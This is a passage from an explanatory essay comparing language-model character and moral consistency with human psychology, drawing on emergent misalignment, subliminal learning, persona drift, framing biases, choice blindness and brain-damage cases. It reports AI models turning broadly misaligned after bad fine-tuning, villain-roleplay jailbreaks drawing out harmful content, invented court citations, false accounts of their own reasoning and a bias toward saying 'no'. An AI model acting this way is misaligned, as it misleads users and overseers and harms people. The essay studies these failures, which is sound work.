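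Inoculation prompting better supports the idea that character matters. Developers keep the insecure code in the training examples but rewrite the user's message so that it asks for insecure code. The model then learns from the same code without becoming broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues argue that someone who writes insecure code on request is merely following instructions, so the examples no longer suggest that the Assistant is malicious.

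The protection is incomplete. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models inoculated with an instruction to be evil behaved normally by default, but became misaligned again if someone told them that they were evil. Telling them "You write secure code" also brought out some of the bad behaviour, which no ordinary idea of character would predict. The mention of code had apparently become a cue by itself.

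### A liking for cats, passed on in numbers

Subliminal learning is even harder to explain with human ideas of character. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing more than numbers and separators, and train a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction, but when asked for its favourite animal, it may say the cat.

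The effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it with LoRA, a common training method that takes little compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. The effect was usually strongest with an add-on of intermediate size, and it vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing text that states what the model is. They trained one student to prefer wolves under a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in about 1% when the prompt identified it as Qwen.

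*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) report that other groups have also found subliminal learning fragile. The original experiments found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues could not check how it arises there because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training service.

Subliminal learning has no human counterpart, since a person can't acquire a love of cats from a list of numbers. But it is weak evidence about values when the resulting preference depends on whether the prompt says "ChatGPT" or "Qwen". In that case, the student model has learned to link certain words with certain outputs, which falls well short of holding a value.

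### Human content, weakly held

Most of the larger changes follow human ideas of character. Models trained on bad advice act like crooks, models trained on old bird names act like Victorians, and models discussing machine consciousness start to sound like mystics. The vices that appear are familiar human ones. If post-training had only taught an alien system good manners, one might instead expect bad training to uncover strange goals, or just to produce more bad code. The models have clearly learned a great deal about human values, including how people who lack them talk. But they could represent those values without holding them, as a novelist can write a convincing murderer, and this evidence only shows that they can represent them.

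A different kind of evidence is that a model's character can change after it reads a few pages of text. Leaving aside dissociative disorders, this doesn't happen to adults. A historian can read Hitler's speeches all week and only learn about Hitler, because she knows who she is from her memories, her body and the people in her life. A model has little to go on beyond its training and the text in front of it, and it may treat that text as evidence of who is speaking. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the Assistant character.

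Both readings can be right, because a model may have learned human values in detail and still be easily moved to express someone else's. The argument's second premise depends only on how weakly the model holds those values.

Actors show that playing a villain need not have this effect. Someone can play Iago every night for a year without betraying his colleagues, and he wouldn't really hurt anyone on stage if the script called for it. Models often fail to keep the role separate from their conduct. Jailbreaks that asked the models Lu and colleagues tested to play a villain drew out real harmful content between 65% and 89% of the time. With activation capping, however, Qwen kept its values while playing the broker of inside information, much as an actor does, and refused unethical requests or pointed the user to lawful alternatives. So the weak hold may come from how developers have trained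 these models, which they could change.

### Indoctrination and moral corruption

People's values do change under pressure. During the Korean War, Chinese captors put American prisoners through political lessons, often for many months, and used hunger and isolation to pressure them further. Of the several thousand who survived, 21 refused to go home, and most of those later returned to the United States. Sydney declared its love within two hours, without comparable pressure.

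Conduct can change much faster than values. The historian Christopher Browning described a German police battalion of about 500 men, mostly middle-aged reservists, whose commander told them one morning in July 1942 that they were to shoot the Jews of a Polish village. The commander offered to excuse anyone who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. By nightfall the battalion had killed about 1,500 people. The men had lived under Nazi propaganda for nine years and faced orders and pressure from their comrades, so the morning's speech was not the whole cause. Still, the case shows that a decent person's behaviour can collapse in a day. Grok's episode involved milder forms of the same pressures, an instruction from its operator and the company of extremists.

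People and models differ more in what triggers a change of character than in how fast it happens. Corruption in people usually spreads to similar conduct, as when an accountant who hides one bad quarter goes on to hide the next. A programmer who wrote 6,000 careless scripts would pick up bad habits and perhaps some cynicism, but would be very unlikely to start recommending bank robbery. We might well expect someone who deliberately sabotaged 6,000 customers, however, to be dangerous in other situations. How humanlike emergent misalignment looks therefore depends on whether the training examples seem careless or malicious. Inoculation prompting also has a human parallel, since a teacher who writes insecure code for a security class does not become a criminal.

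Models seem least like people in how they recover. A model that has drifted during a conversation normally starts the next one as the Assistant again, because the conversation has not changed its parameters, whereas people who leave a cult may need years to recover. Even when GPT-4o had been trained into misalignment, Wang and colleagues restored it almost completely with about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. If a hundred or so examples can restore a good character that several thousand had removed, neither character seems deeply ingrained.

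Recovery may not always be this quick. Rao and colleagues found at first that their Qwen model also seemed to recover after about 40 examples of safe financial advice, and that it then resisted a second round of bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again. Wang and colleagues used a different model and different data, so their result may still hold. If it also depends on an unintended difference between the good and bad examples, a corrupted model would be harder to reform than it looked, and in that respect more like a corrupted person.

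## Are models less consistent in their moral judgements than people?

A model can contradict itself without any change of character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its written reasoning that the sum was correct. It then began its reply by calling the sum incorrect, reversed this in the next sentence, apologised for the confusion and confirmed that the sum was correct. Marks and colleagues, who report the exchange, remark that people on the internet do not often switch back and forth like this over simple facts.

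The model had just worked out the right answer, so it did not lack the ability. Marks and colleagues blame a strong tendency to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. Their best guess is that the language model has learned that the Assistant is knowledgeable, but also that it says "No" to such questions, perhaps because they are often trick questions. An actor given conflicting stage directions might be similarly unconvincing. Telling the model that the question is not a trick could test the trick-question explanation. If the tendency comes from an expectation of trick questions, it should weaken, whereas a mere verbal habit would probably persist.

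Anyone can spot a mistake in a sum by checking it. A model's automatic "No" to a moral question could easily pass for a considered judgement, because there is no similar way to check it.

### A different value, or no settled one

Suppose researchers ask a model many times how wrong it is to read a friend's diary, on a scale from 1 to 9, and that the human norm is 6. They can measure how far the model is from people by squaring the distance between each answer and 6 and averaging the results. This average splits into two parts:

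expected squared error = (average answer − human norm)² + variance of the answers.

In statistics, bias is the average answer minus the norm, and variance is the average squared distance between the answers and their own average. If the norm is 6, a model that always answers 3 has a bias of −3 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 9. A model that alternates between 3 and 9 has no bias because its answers average 6, but each answer is 3 away from that average, so its variance and mean squared error are both 9.

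The model that always answers 3 seems to have a different value from most people, since it treats reading someone's diary as less serious. The model that alternates has no settled value, even though its average matches people's. Someone who asked each model once and got a 3 both times could not tell them apart. A model that alternates between 2 and 6 has both faults, with a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4.

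Studies that repeat a question can find a model consistent when studies that reword it do not. For example, a model that says "No" to everything has zero variance when the same question is repeated. But it contradicts itself if someone asks whether reading someone else's diary is wrong, and then whether it is acceptable.

### Do errors scatter as tasks get longer?

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split to ask how AI systems are likely to fail as they improve. If errors come mostly from bias, a failing system will seem to pursue the wrong goal, whereas if they come mostly from variance, its failures will look more like industrial accidents. In a blog post about the work, the researchers imagine such an accident, in which an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

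They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Their main measure is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which they call error-incoherence. It runs from 0, when a model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction. (For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the split designed for probabilities instead of squared distances.)

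Errors were more scattered on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Harder questions usually take longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had more scattered errors than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions tended to be more scattered, though this trend was noisy.

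*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, objects that the paper measures incoherence as a share of a model's error, which doesn't show how much error there is. A model that is almost never wrong counts as highly incoherent if its few errors are scattered, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. The post also argues that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments.

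In the thread below the post, the researchers behind the paper accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some of their claims about future systems. They revised their blog post, which now calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent. They kept their main point. One of them replied that even in a nearly perfect model, scattered errors would be better news than consistent ones, because the bad behaviour would be less likely to serve a single goal across many runs.

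The authors call the result on length their most robust finding, but *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions what it shows about models. A short argument may justify only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one can make almost any of them look plausible. In that case, longer attempts would lead to more varied answers from people as well as models.

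That objection matters here because the study gave people none of these tasks. People also make stranger mistakes in the tenth hour of a job than in the first, so scattered errors on long tasks do not yet show that models differ from people. Bias can also be measured only against a correct answer, so for open-ended questions about AI safety, Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the answers varied. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently on nearly every attempt, which suggests it had no settled view on the matter, at least when asked that way.

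Variance is easier to correct than bias. Averaging several independent answers from the model that alternates between 3 and 9 divides the variance by the number of answers, so averaging nine reduces it from 9 to 1. Averaging doesn't correct the model that always answers 3. Hägele and colleagues point out that it also doesn't help with actions that can't be undone. A system that has sent nine different emails, for example, can't average them afterwards.

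### Rewording the dilemma

The most direct comparison of moral consistency comes from Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave the same 22 problems to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide or to report wrongdoing at work. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, as when people need to save water in a drought.

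People tend to judge harm they cause by acting more severely than harm they allow by doing nothing. Psychologists call this omission bias, and the models showed it more strongly. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports answers to questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job that you hate but that helps many people. The human participants chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

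The models also had a bias towards "no" that could reverse their advice. If your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call, a model might answer "no" both when you ask whether to leave the call and help and when you ask whether to stay on the call. In everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, the gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. With a gap of 34 points, a model could give the same advice a third of the time under one wording and two thirds of the time under the other.

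This probably has little to do with morality. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Cheung and colleagues did not test, showed what looks like the same habit when it answered "No" about 3 + 5, which is not a moral question. The habit seems to come from post-training. In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases, while the base model and a version trained on people's answers in psychology experiments had neither. A base model that answered almost at random would also show no bias, so the comparison depends on how sensible its answers were otherwise. Developers who judged and rewarded each reply separately may have had no way to notice that the replies contradicted each other.

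Oh and Demberg's *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) found that models' answers to moral questions were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". It concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) posed dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare and found that the same model's preferences varied with the language of the question.

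Other researchers have given models social-science surveys to find out which culture's values the models hold. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind such studies: that the results reflect the model and not the design of the survey, that a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues will agree with it on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model answer as a member of a given culture would. They found that these assumptions did not hold reliably, and they recommend that researchers check whether their results hold when the method changes before publishing them.

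Some of this instability may come from making models choose. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, when ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet replied that they had no moral preferences, they received a standard message asking them to pick an option anyway. A person with no opinion who has to tick a box may well tick the first one. If models do the same, an answer that changes with the labels shows that the model had no preference on that question, but it may still have firm preferences on others.

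### Preferences that fit together

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, seems to find the opposite. They asked language models to choose between outcomes in many scenarios and checked whether the choices fitted a single utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much it is worth. A model that prefers A to B and B to C, for instance, should also prefer A to C. The researchers also checked whether models value gambles consistently. If one outcome is worth 10 and another 2, a coin flip between them should be worth 6. More capable models made choices that fitted such a function better, and the researchers concluded that models develop value systems of their own as they get larger.

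Both results can be true, partly because researchers usually pool many answers when they fit a utility function. Suppose a model chooses A over B 90% of the time when A comes first and 30% of the time when A comes second. Averaged over both orders, it chooses A 60% of the time, which a utility function can represent as a slight preference for A. A robustness study would find that swapping the options changed how often the model chose A by 60 percentage points. As in the diary example, the average answer can be stable and sensible while individual answers vary widely.

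The studies also vary different things. Mazeika and colleagues mostly change the outcomes and look for a pattern across the choices. Khan and colleagues, and Oh and Demberg, change how they ask the question and look for differences in the answers. A model could rank a hundred outcomes without contradiction under one question format and still rank them in a different order under another.

Difficulty may also matter. Most pairs of outcomes are probably easy to rank because one is much better than the other, while researchers choose moral dilemmas because they are hard. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models became more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones, so the results of the two kinds of study should diverge as models get larger.

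More recent models seem to have recognisable moral profiles. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would break a moral duty, while Grok 4.2 carried out morally charged requests that other models refused. Differences this large suggest that developers have trained lasting dispositions into the models. On the same benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the easiest to steer, so these dispositions may be firmer in some models than in others. This doesn't make the dispositions human, since a perfectly consistent utility function can still assign high value to the wrong things.

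### People who defend the opposite view

The best-known framing effect comes from an experiment published in 1981, in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. Participants could choose a programme that would save 200 people for certain, or one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. About 72% chose the certain option. When another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, only 22% chose it. Later replications have generally found a smaller effect, but the original difference of 50 percentage points is larger than the widest gap between "yes" and "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in any model.

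The comparison is rough, because Tversky and Kahneman designed their problem to produce a large effect and Cheung and colleagues were measuring something else. It still shows that people's consistency depends on how the wording changes. People react to the swap from "saved" to "die" because it draws attention to the deaths. Reversing a yes-or-no question doesn't highlight anything in particular, and people mostly give the same advice.

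Some human framing effects also appear in models. People are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several by diverting a trolley from a distance than by pushing someone off a footbridge. *A moral Turing test* reports the same pattern in GPT-3.5.

Framing experiments often give each wording to a different group, so they do not show whether any one person contradicts themselves. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) showed individuals doing so. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements from 1 to 9. Some people got general principles, and others got current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The survey was on a clipboard, and some of the statements on its first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When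 people folded the page over to continue, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed another set of statements underneath, some of which said the opposite. The ratings stayed on the page, so someone who had strongly agreed that governments should not monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should.

The researchers then asked people to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the researchers had reversed. People noticed just under half of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. In all, 69% of people accepted at least one reversed answer. Many then argued clearly and coherently for the view they had rejected a few minutes earlier.

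Their original opinions had been fairly firm, since the reversals they missed moved their position by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People who said they had strong moral views in general were no better at noticing reversals. People with stronger opinions on the particular statement noticed more often, but those who had chosen 1 or 9 still missed 31.4% of the reversals.

Psychologists call this choice blindness, and it is not limited to moral opinions. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first such experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then had to justify their choice while holding the photograph they had rejected. They failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time. According to *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya,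 Gupta and colleagues, 2014), people may even like the rejected option more just afterwards.

The people in the park probably defended the wrong view partly because they trusted the paper over their memory, as they might trust a bank statement, and wanted to be consistent with what they thought they had said. But a person who holds a value firmly should still find it odd to read that he supports the opposite.

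Researchers could run a similar test on a model by secretly editing its earlier answer in the transcript and asking it to explain that answer. Defending the edited answer would be less surprising in a model than it was in people, because the transcript is the model's only memory of its answer.

### Differences of kind and of degree

People have omission bias, and the models Cheung and colleagues tested had more of it, so the difference is one of degree. The same is true of sensitivity to framing, at least where the new wording draws attention to something morally relevant. People also readily defend views they have just rejected, so this failure is not peculiar to models.

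It is harder to say whether the models' systematic tendency to answer "no" is a difference of degree or of kind. Cheung and colleagues did not find it in people, but survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. So people can also answer out of habit, though usually by agreeing and, on Cheung and colleagues' figures, with much less effect on their advice. The effect of changing "Case 1" to "(A)" is a better candidate for a difference of kind, because it is hard to see why a new label would change anyone's mind about right and wrong. However, Oh and Demberg's result concerns only models, and people with no opinion might be swayed slightly.

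Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the clearest difference in kind from people when it did its sum. It contradicted a conclusion it had reached a moment earlier, though nobody had tricked or pressured it. People who contradict themselves have usually forgotten what they said, have something to gain, or did not notice that the two statements conflict. However, the model corrected itself in the next sentence, which most people in the park did not do.

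As with miscounted letters, the failures that look least human seem to have the least to do with values. A tendency to say "no" and a sensitivity to labels affect a model's answers to questions of any kind and seem to have more influence when the model has no strong preference. They would matter much more if they could also overturn an otherwise firm judgement. In Hall and colleagues' survey, people were more likely to notice a reversal the more strongly they had agreed or disagreed. Researchers could look for the same pattern in models by measuring the gap between "yes" and "no" both on questions with an obvious answer, such as whether to help a poisoner, and on dilemmas that divide thoughtful people. If the gap vanished on the obvious questions, the bias would do little more than break ties, but if it stayed as wide, the model could hardly be said to hold the value at all.

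## Do brain damage and mental illness supply the missing human counterparts?

Most of the people compared with models so far have been healthy adults. Some patients with brain damage or mental illness invent memories, or keep repeating an action they know is wrong. If the strange failures of language models resemble those of these patients, the models' failures may fall within the human range, and the argument's second premise would lose much of its support.

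Besides what triggered and caused a patient's failure, it helps to ask how long it lasts, whether the patient notices it (doctors call this insight), and whether anything reverses it.

### Invented facts and invented reasons

The neurologist Armin Schnider described a 58-year-old woman who was in hospital after a blood vessel burst in her brain. She was convinced that she was at home and had to feed her baby, although her child was over thirty. She was confabulating, which means sincerely reporting a false memory. Schnider proposes that a brain region above the eyes normally separates memories that matter now from those that don't, and that damage there lets old ones through.

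Language models invent facts just as fluently. In 2023 a court fined two New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. Some patients are equally unaware of their own faults. V. S. Ramachandran asked a woman with a paralysed left arm to clap. She moved her right hand as though it were meeting the left, and insisted she was clapping.

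The causes seem to differ. Schnider's patient had a real memory and a faulty check on it. ChatGPT had no real cases to remember, but it had learned what a citation looks like and had not learned to admit ignorance reliably. The patient's belief also guided what she did all day, while a model may no longer treat an invented case as real once someone asks about it in a new conversation. A student who bluffs in an exam is in some ways a closer match, except that he knows he is bluffing.

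False explanations of one's own behaviour are a better match between people and language models. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once, a chicken's claw to the left half, which controls speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. He then picked matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that answered had no information about the snowy scene.

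In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal components estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Like the patient, it gave the explanation that would usually be right, without access to what had actually happened. People with healthy brains also do this, as when participants in Hall and colleagues' survey defended opinions they had never expressed.

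### Fluent speech that goes wrong

Receptive aphasia is a disorder of understanding language that often follows a stroke. People with its best-known form, Wernicke's aphasia, speak with normal rhythm and grammar but often make no sense. Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia*, asked whether the resemblance between this speech and the output of language models extends to what happens inside the brain and the model.

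Researchers analysed brain scans, taken at rest, of 234 stroke patients with aphasia and of comparison groups without it. They identified patterns that brain activity tends to settle into, then calculated how long each person's activity stayed in each pattern and how often it moved between each pair of patterns. They summarised each set of numbers with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the values are equal and approaches 1 when a few values make up nearly all of the total. In receptive aphasia, the frequencies of movement between patterns were unusually unequal, and patients with more unequal frequencies understood language less well.

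The researchers then applied the method to four language models: ALBERT, GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and a Japanese relative of Llama. Both coefficients were much higher in the models than in healthy people or in patients whose main difficulty was producing speech. The models' coefficients were close to those of the patients with Wernicke's aphasia.

There were only six of those patients, so finding no clear difference between them and the models is weak evidence that the two are similar. The models were small, and the researchers recorded their activity after giving them random inputs. The two numbers used for the comparison also leave out a great deal. Other scientists have used the same method on rodents' gut bacteria, so it can describe systems that have little in common. Watanabe and colleagues warn that the causes may differ, because a stroke damages networks that match words to meanings, while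 what models make up seems to be related to inaccurate knowledge from pre-training.

### Loops, cues and changes of identity

In a standard test of frontal lobe damage, patients sort cards by colour until the examiner changes the rule to shape without warning and starts telling them they are wrong. Healthy people soon switch. Many patients keep sorting by colour, sometimes while saying it is wrong, which neurologists call perseveration. Language models get stuck too. In 2023, for example, an early agent program called Auto-GPT ran up bills by pointlessly repeating the same tasks. When a model repeats a phrase, its own output becomes part of the text it has to continue, which makes another repetition more likely. A new message often ends the loop, though a patient's difficulty with changing rules can last for years.

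The French neurologist François Lhermitte found a symptom he called utilisation behaviour. When he put a pair of glasses in front of certain patients with frontal damage, they put them on. When he put down a second pair and then a third, they put each one on over the last. They explained that they had thought they were supposed to use them.

The behavior of Lhermitte's patients is the nearest human match for the model that answered the word "prompt" in curly brackets with pages of Python. In both cases something familiar triggered the habit that usually goes with it, and nothing stopped the habit when it didn't suit the situation. Healthy people have milder lapses, such as William James's example of people who went to their bedroom to change for dinner and ended up getting into bed. But everyday objects triggered the patients' responses, whereas the model handles most messages sensibly and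 rarely receives input like the bracketed word.

Persona switching seems to have an obvious counterpart in dissociative identity disorder, in which a person appears to have two or more identities that take turns in control. Some psychiatrists regard the disorder as a response to severe childhood trauma, while others think patients learn the role from therapists, books and films. In 2003 Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues tested patients who said that one identity could not remember words another had learned. The tests showed that the memories had carried over. A model's characters likewise draw on a single set of parameters. If the sceptics are right, the patients are acting out a character absorbed from their culture, which is close to how the persona selection model explains the Assistant. However, patients usually develop their identities over years, whereas a model can switch personas after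 a few pages of text.

### Diagnosing machines

Resemblances like these have led some researchers to draw up diagnostic manuals for AI. The most elaborate is *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), which lists 32 disorders in seven groups, from problems with knowledge to problems with values. It calls invented facts "Synthetic Confabulation", false accounts of one's own reasoning "Falsified Introspection", and the appearance of a malicious character "Personality Inversion". It explicitly treats the comparison with mental illness as an analogy and makes no claim about suffering or consciousness.

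In a pilot test, twelve people read about twenty incidents and chose the best of three diagnoses for each. On average they agreed with the most popular choice 83.8% of the time. Twelve people choosing at random would agree with it about 48% of the time, so the participants evidently shared some understanding of the diagnoses. But their agreement does not show that cases given the same diagnosis have the same cause. One of the incidents was a fault in March 2023 that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It came from ordinary data-storage software and did not involve the language model.

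*M-CARE* (2026), a system for reporting AI faults as clinical cases, sorts its twenty cases by cause and distinguishes faults caused by a model's instructions from faults in the trained model itself. As a warning against sorting by symptom, it uses the example of Thomas Sydenham, who in the seventeenth century classified fevers by whether they came and went or stayed constant. Malaria, typhoid and an infection of the heart can all cause a fever that comes and goes, but they need different treatments. Grok's Hitler episode and the models trained on bad advice show why sorting by cause is useful. In both cases the models acted like villains, but changing the instructions could end the first problem, while the second required more training.

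*Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) argues that any claim of mental disorder in an AI system needs evidence from its internal processing. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses an experiment in which GPT-4 filled in a clinical anxiety questionnaire. GPT-4's score rose after it read about traumatic events such as an ambush, and fell again when a relaxation exercise followed. GPT-4 might have been in a state resembling anxiety, or it might have given the answers that its training text made likely after such a story.

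To see whether the second explanation was enough, Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts. The models predicted the rise and the fall, and roughly how large each would be. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish anxiety from a plausible continuation of the text. When they repeated it on several models, one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a larger fall in its score after relaxation than any of the forecasts. They think this should be investigated inside the model, but do not yet regard it as evidence of an internal state.

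They also reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies of machines trained on text had tested this explanation and ruled it out. Three studies had tested one theory of a human condition against rival theories, but none was conclusive. Language models classified the studies, though two models from different developers agreed on the overall class of 41 of them.

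Animal research shows that when different mechanisms would produce the same symptoms, it can take decades to tell which one is responsible. Dogs given electric shocks they can't control later fail to escape shocks even when they could. For decades psychologists thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did would help. A rival theory held that passivity is the natural response to prolonged shock, and that animals with control learn to suppress it. The two theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment until researchers silenced part of the frontal cortex in rats while the rats were turning a wheel to stop the shocks. The rats still learned to use the wheel, but a day later, in a new task, they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which supported the rival theory.

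The objection that shared symptoms do not show shared mechanisms therefore seems right, and it applies to most of the pairs so far. Some of these pairs are less likely than the anxiety scores to result from imitating text about patients. For example, ChatGPT presumably did not invent court decisions because it had read about confabulation. But even where the model is not imitating such text, its mechanism may not resemble the patient's.

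### Knowing what is right without doing it

The patients who matter most to the argument are those whose conduct changed even though they still knew right from wrong. The best known is EVR, the financial controller of a home-building firm. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* describes him as happily married, a father of two and a leader in his community until surgeons removed a large tumour from beneath his frontal lobes. The operation destroyed much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain.

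EVR's intelligence remained superior, and some people thought he was faking his problems. The original 1985 report by Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio, quoted in *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023), describes how he could take hours to choose a restaurant, comparing menus and seating plans and driving to each one to see how busy it was. Against the advice of family and friends, he put all his savings into a partnership with a man his former firm had dismissed, and went bankrupt. His marriage broke down. Eslinger and Damasio called his condition "acquired sociopathy". *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* explains that they contrasted him with people who never learn acceptable behaviour, because he had learned and practised it for most of his life.

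Saver and Damasio (1991), in *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge*, tested the patient's social knowledge. He could think of ways to handle awkward social situations, foresee their consequences and reason about moral dilemmas at least as well as healthy people. Damasio later recalled that after listing many sensible options, the patient said he still wouldn't know what to do.

Damasio proposes that such patients lack the bodily feelings that normally steer people away from bad choices. In his team's gambling task, people draw cards from four decks, two of which pay well but lose more in the long run. Healthy people learn to avoid the bad decks and begin to sweat slightly before reaching for them. Patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing the bad decks and did not sweat beforehand. Messimeris and colleagues caution that people with damage elsewhere in the brain also do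 badly on this task. They find more consistent evidence that ventromedial patients have trouble updating what something is worth. For example, these patients may keep choosing a picture that predicts a certain food after eating their fill of it.

How much moral knowledge these patients keep is also uncertain. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compared 20 such patients with 9 who had damage higher up in the frontal lobes and 23 healthy people. Only the ventromedial patients were worse than the healthy people at reading emotion from nonverbal expressions. In other experiments, such patients were unusually lenient towards someone who tried to kill and failed, and more willing to approve of pushing one person to his death to save several. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that these judgements were hypothetical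 and do not show what the patients would do. In a game with real money, the same patients seemed more emotional than other people and turned down unfair offers more often, although refusing left them with nothing.

EVR's condition is fairly close to that of the models Zhao and colleagues trained to accept harmful requests, which still represented those requests as harmful. In both cases, a limited physical change stopped knowledge from guiding conduct. But adults with this kind of damage mostly harm themselves, through bad investments and broken relationships, and seldom become violent or steal, whereas a model without its refusals will help a stranger harm others.

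According to Messimeris and colleagues, people with ventromedial damage choose less consistently when they face the same options repeatedly, but their preferences still form a coherent order. In the terms of the diary example, the damage mainly adds variance. A model whose advice changes with the labels on the options may likewise have a preference that it expresses unreliably, but we can't infer that from the patients' results.

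### When the damage comes early

*The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* reports that brain injuries earlier in life tend to impair thinking less, but social and moral reasoning more. Two adults who had suffered frontal damage before they were 16 months old had normal basic intellectual abilities and grew up in stable homes with well-adjusted siblings. Both lied and stole, were sometimes violent, and showed no remorse. Unlike EVR, they also did badly on tests of moral reasoning. They approached dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds tend to.

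The two patients with early brain damage heard the same rules as their siblings but never absorbed them. Language models learn moral rules from text well enough to explain Kant, although nobody has built them anything that corresponds to the damaged part of the brain. Neither kind of patient matches this exactly, because EVR once lived by the rules he could still explain, and the two with early damage never properly learned them. Some psychopaths may come closer, since a few studies suggest that they judge moral dilemmas much as other people do but care less about the answers.

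### Values altered by disease and drugs

Frontotemporal dementia can change a person's character over several years, before it noticeably affects memory. Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues (2015) reviewed the records of 2,397 patients at a memory clinic. Among those with the form of the disease that mainly affects behaviour, 37% had broken the law during their illness, for example by stealing or trespassing, compared with 8% of those with Alzheimer's disease. In an earlier study by Mario Mendez and colleagues, patients who had behaved this way said they knew it was wrong and claimed to be sorry, but did little about it.

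A tumour can have a similar effect and be easier to remove. CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior* describes a 40-year-old schoolteacher who had made sexual advances to his stepdaughter. His doctors, Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow of the University of Virginia, found an egg-sized tumour pressing on his right frontal lobe. His sexual interest in children disappeared after surgeons removed the tumour. Burns and Swerdlow reported in their 2003 paper that the interest returned when the tumour grew back and disappeared again after a second operation. He had known throughout that his conduct was unacceptable.

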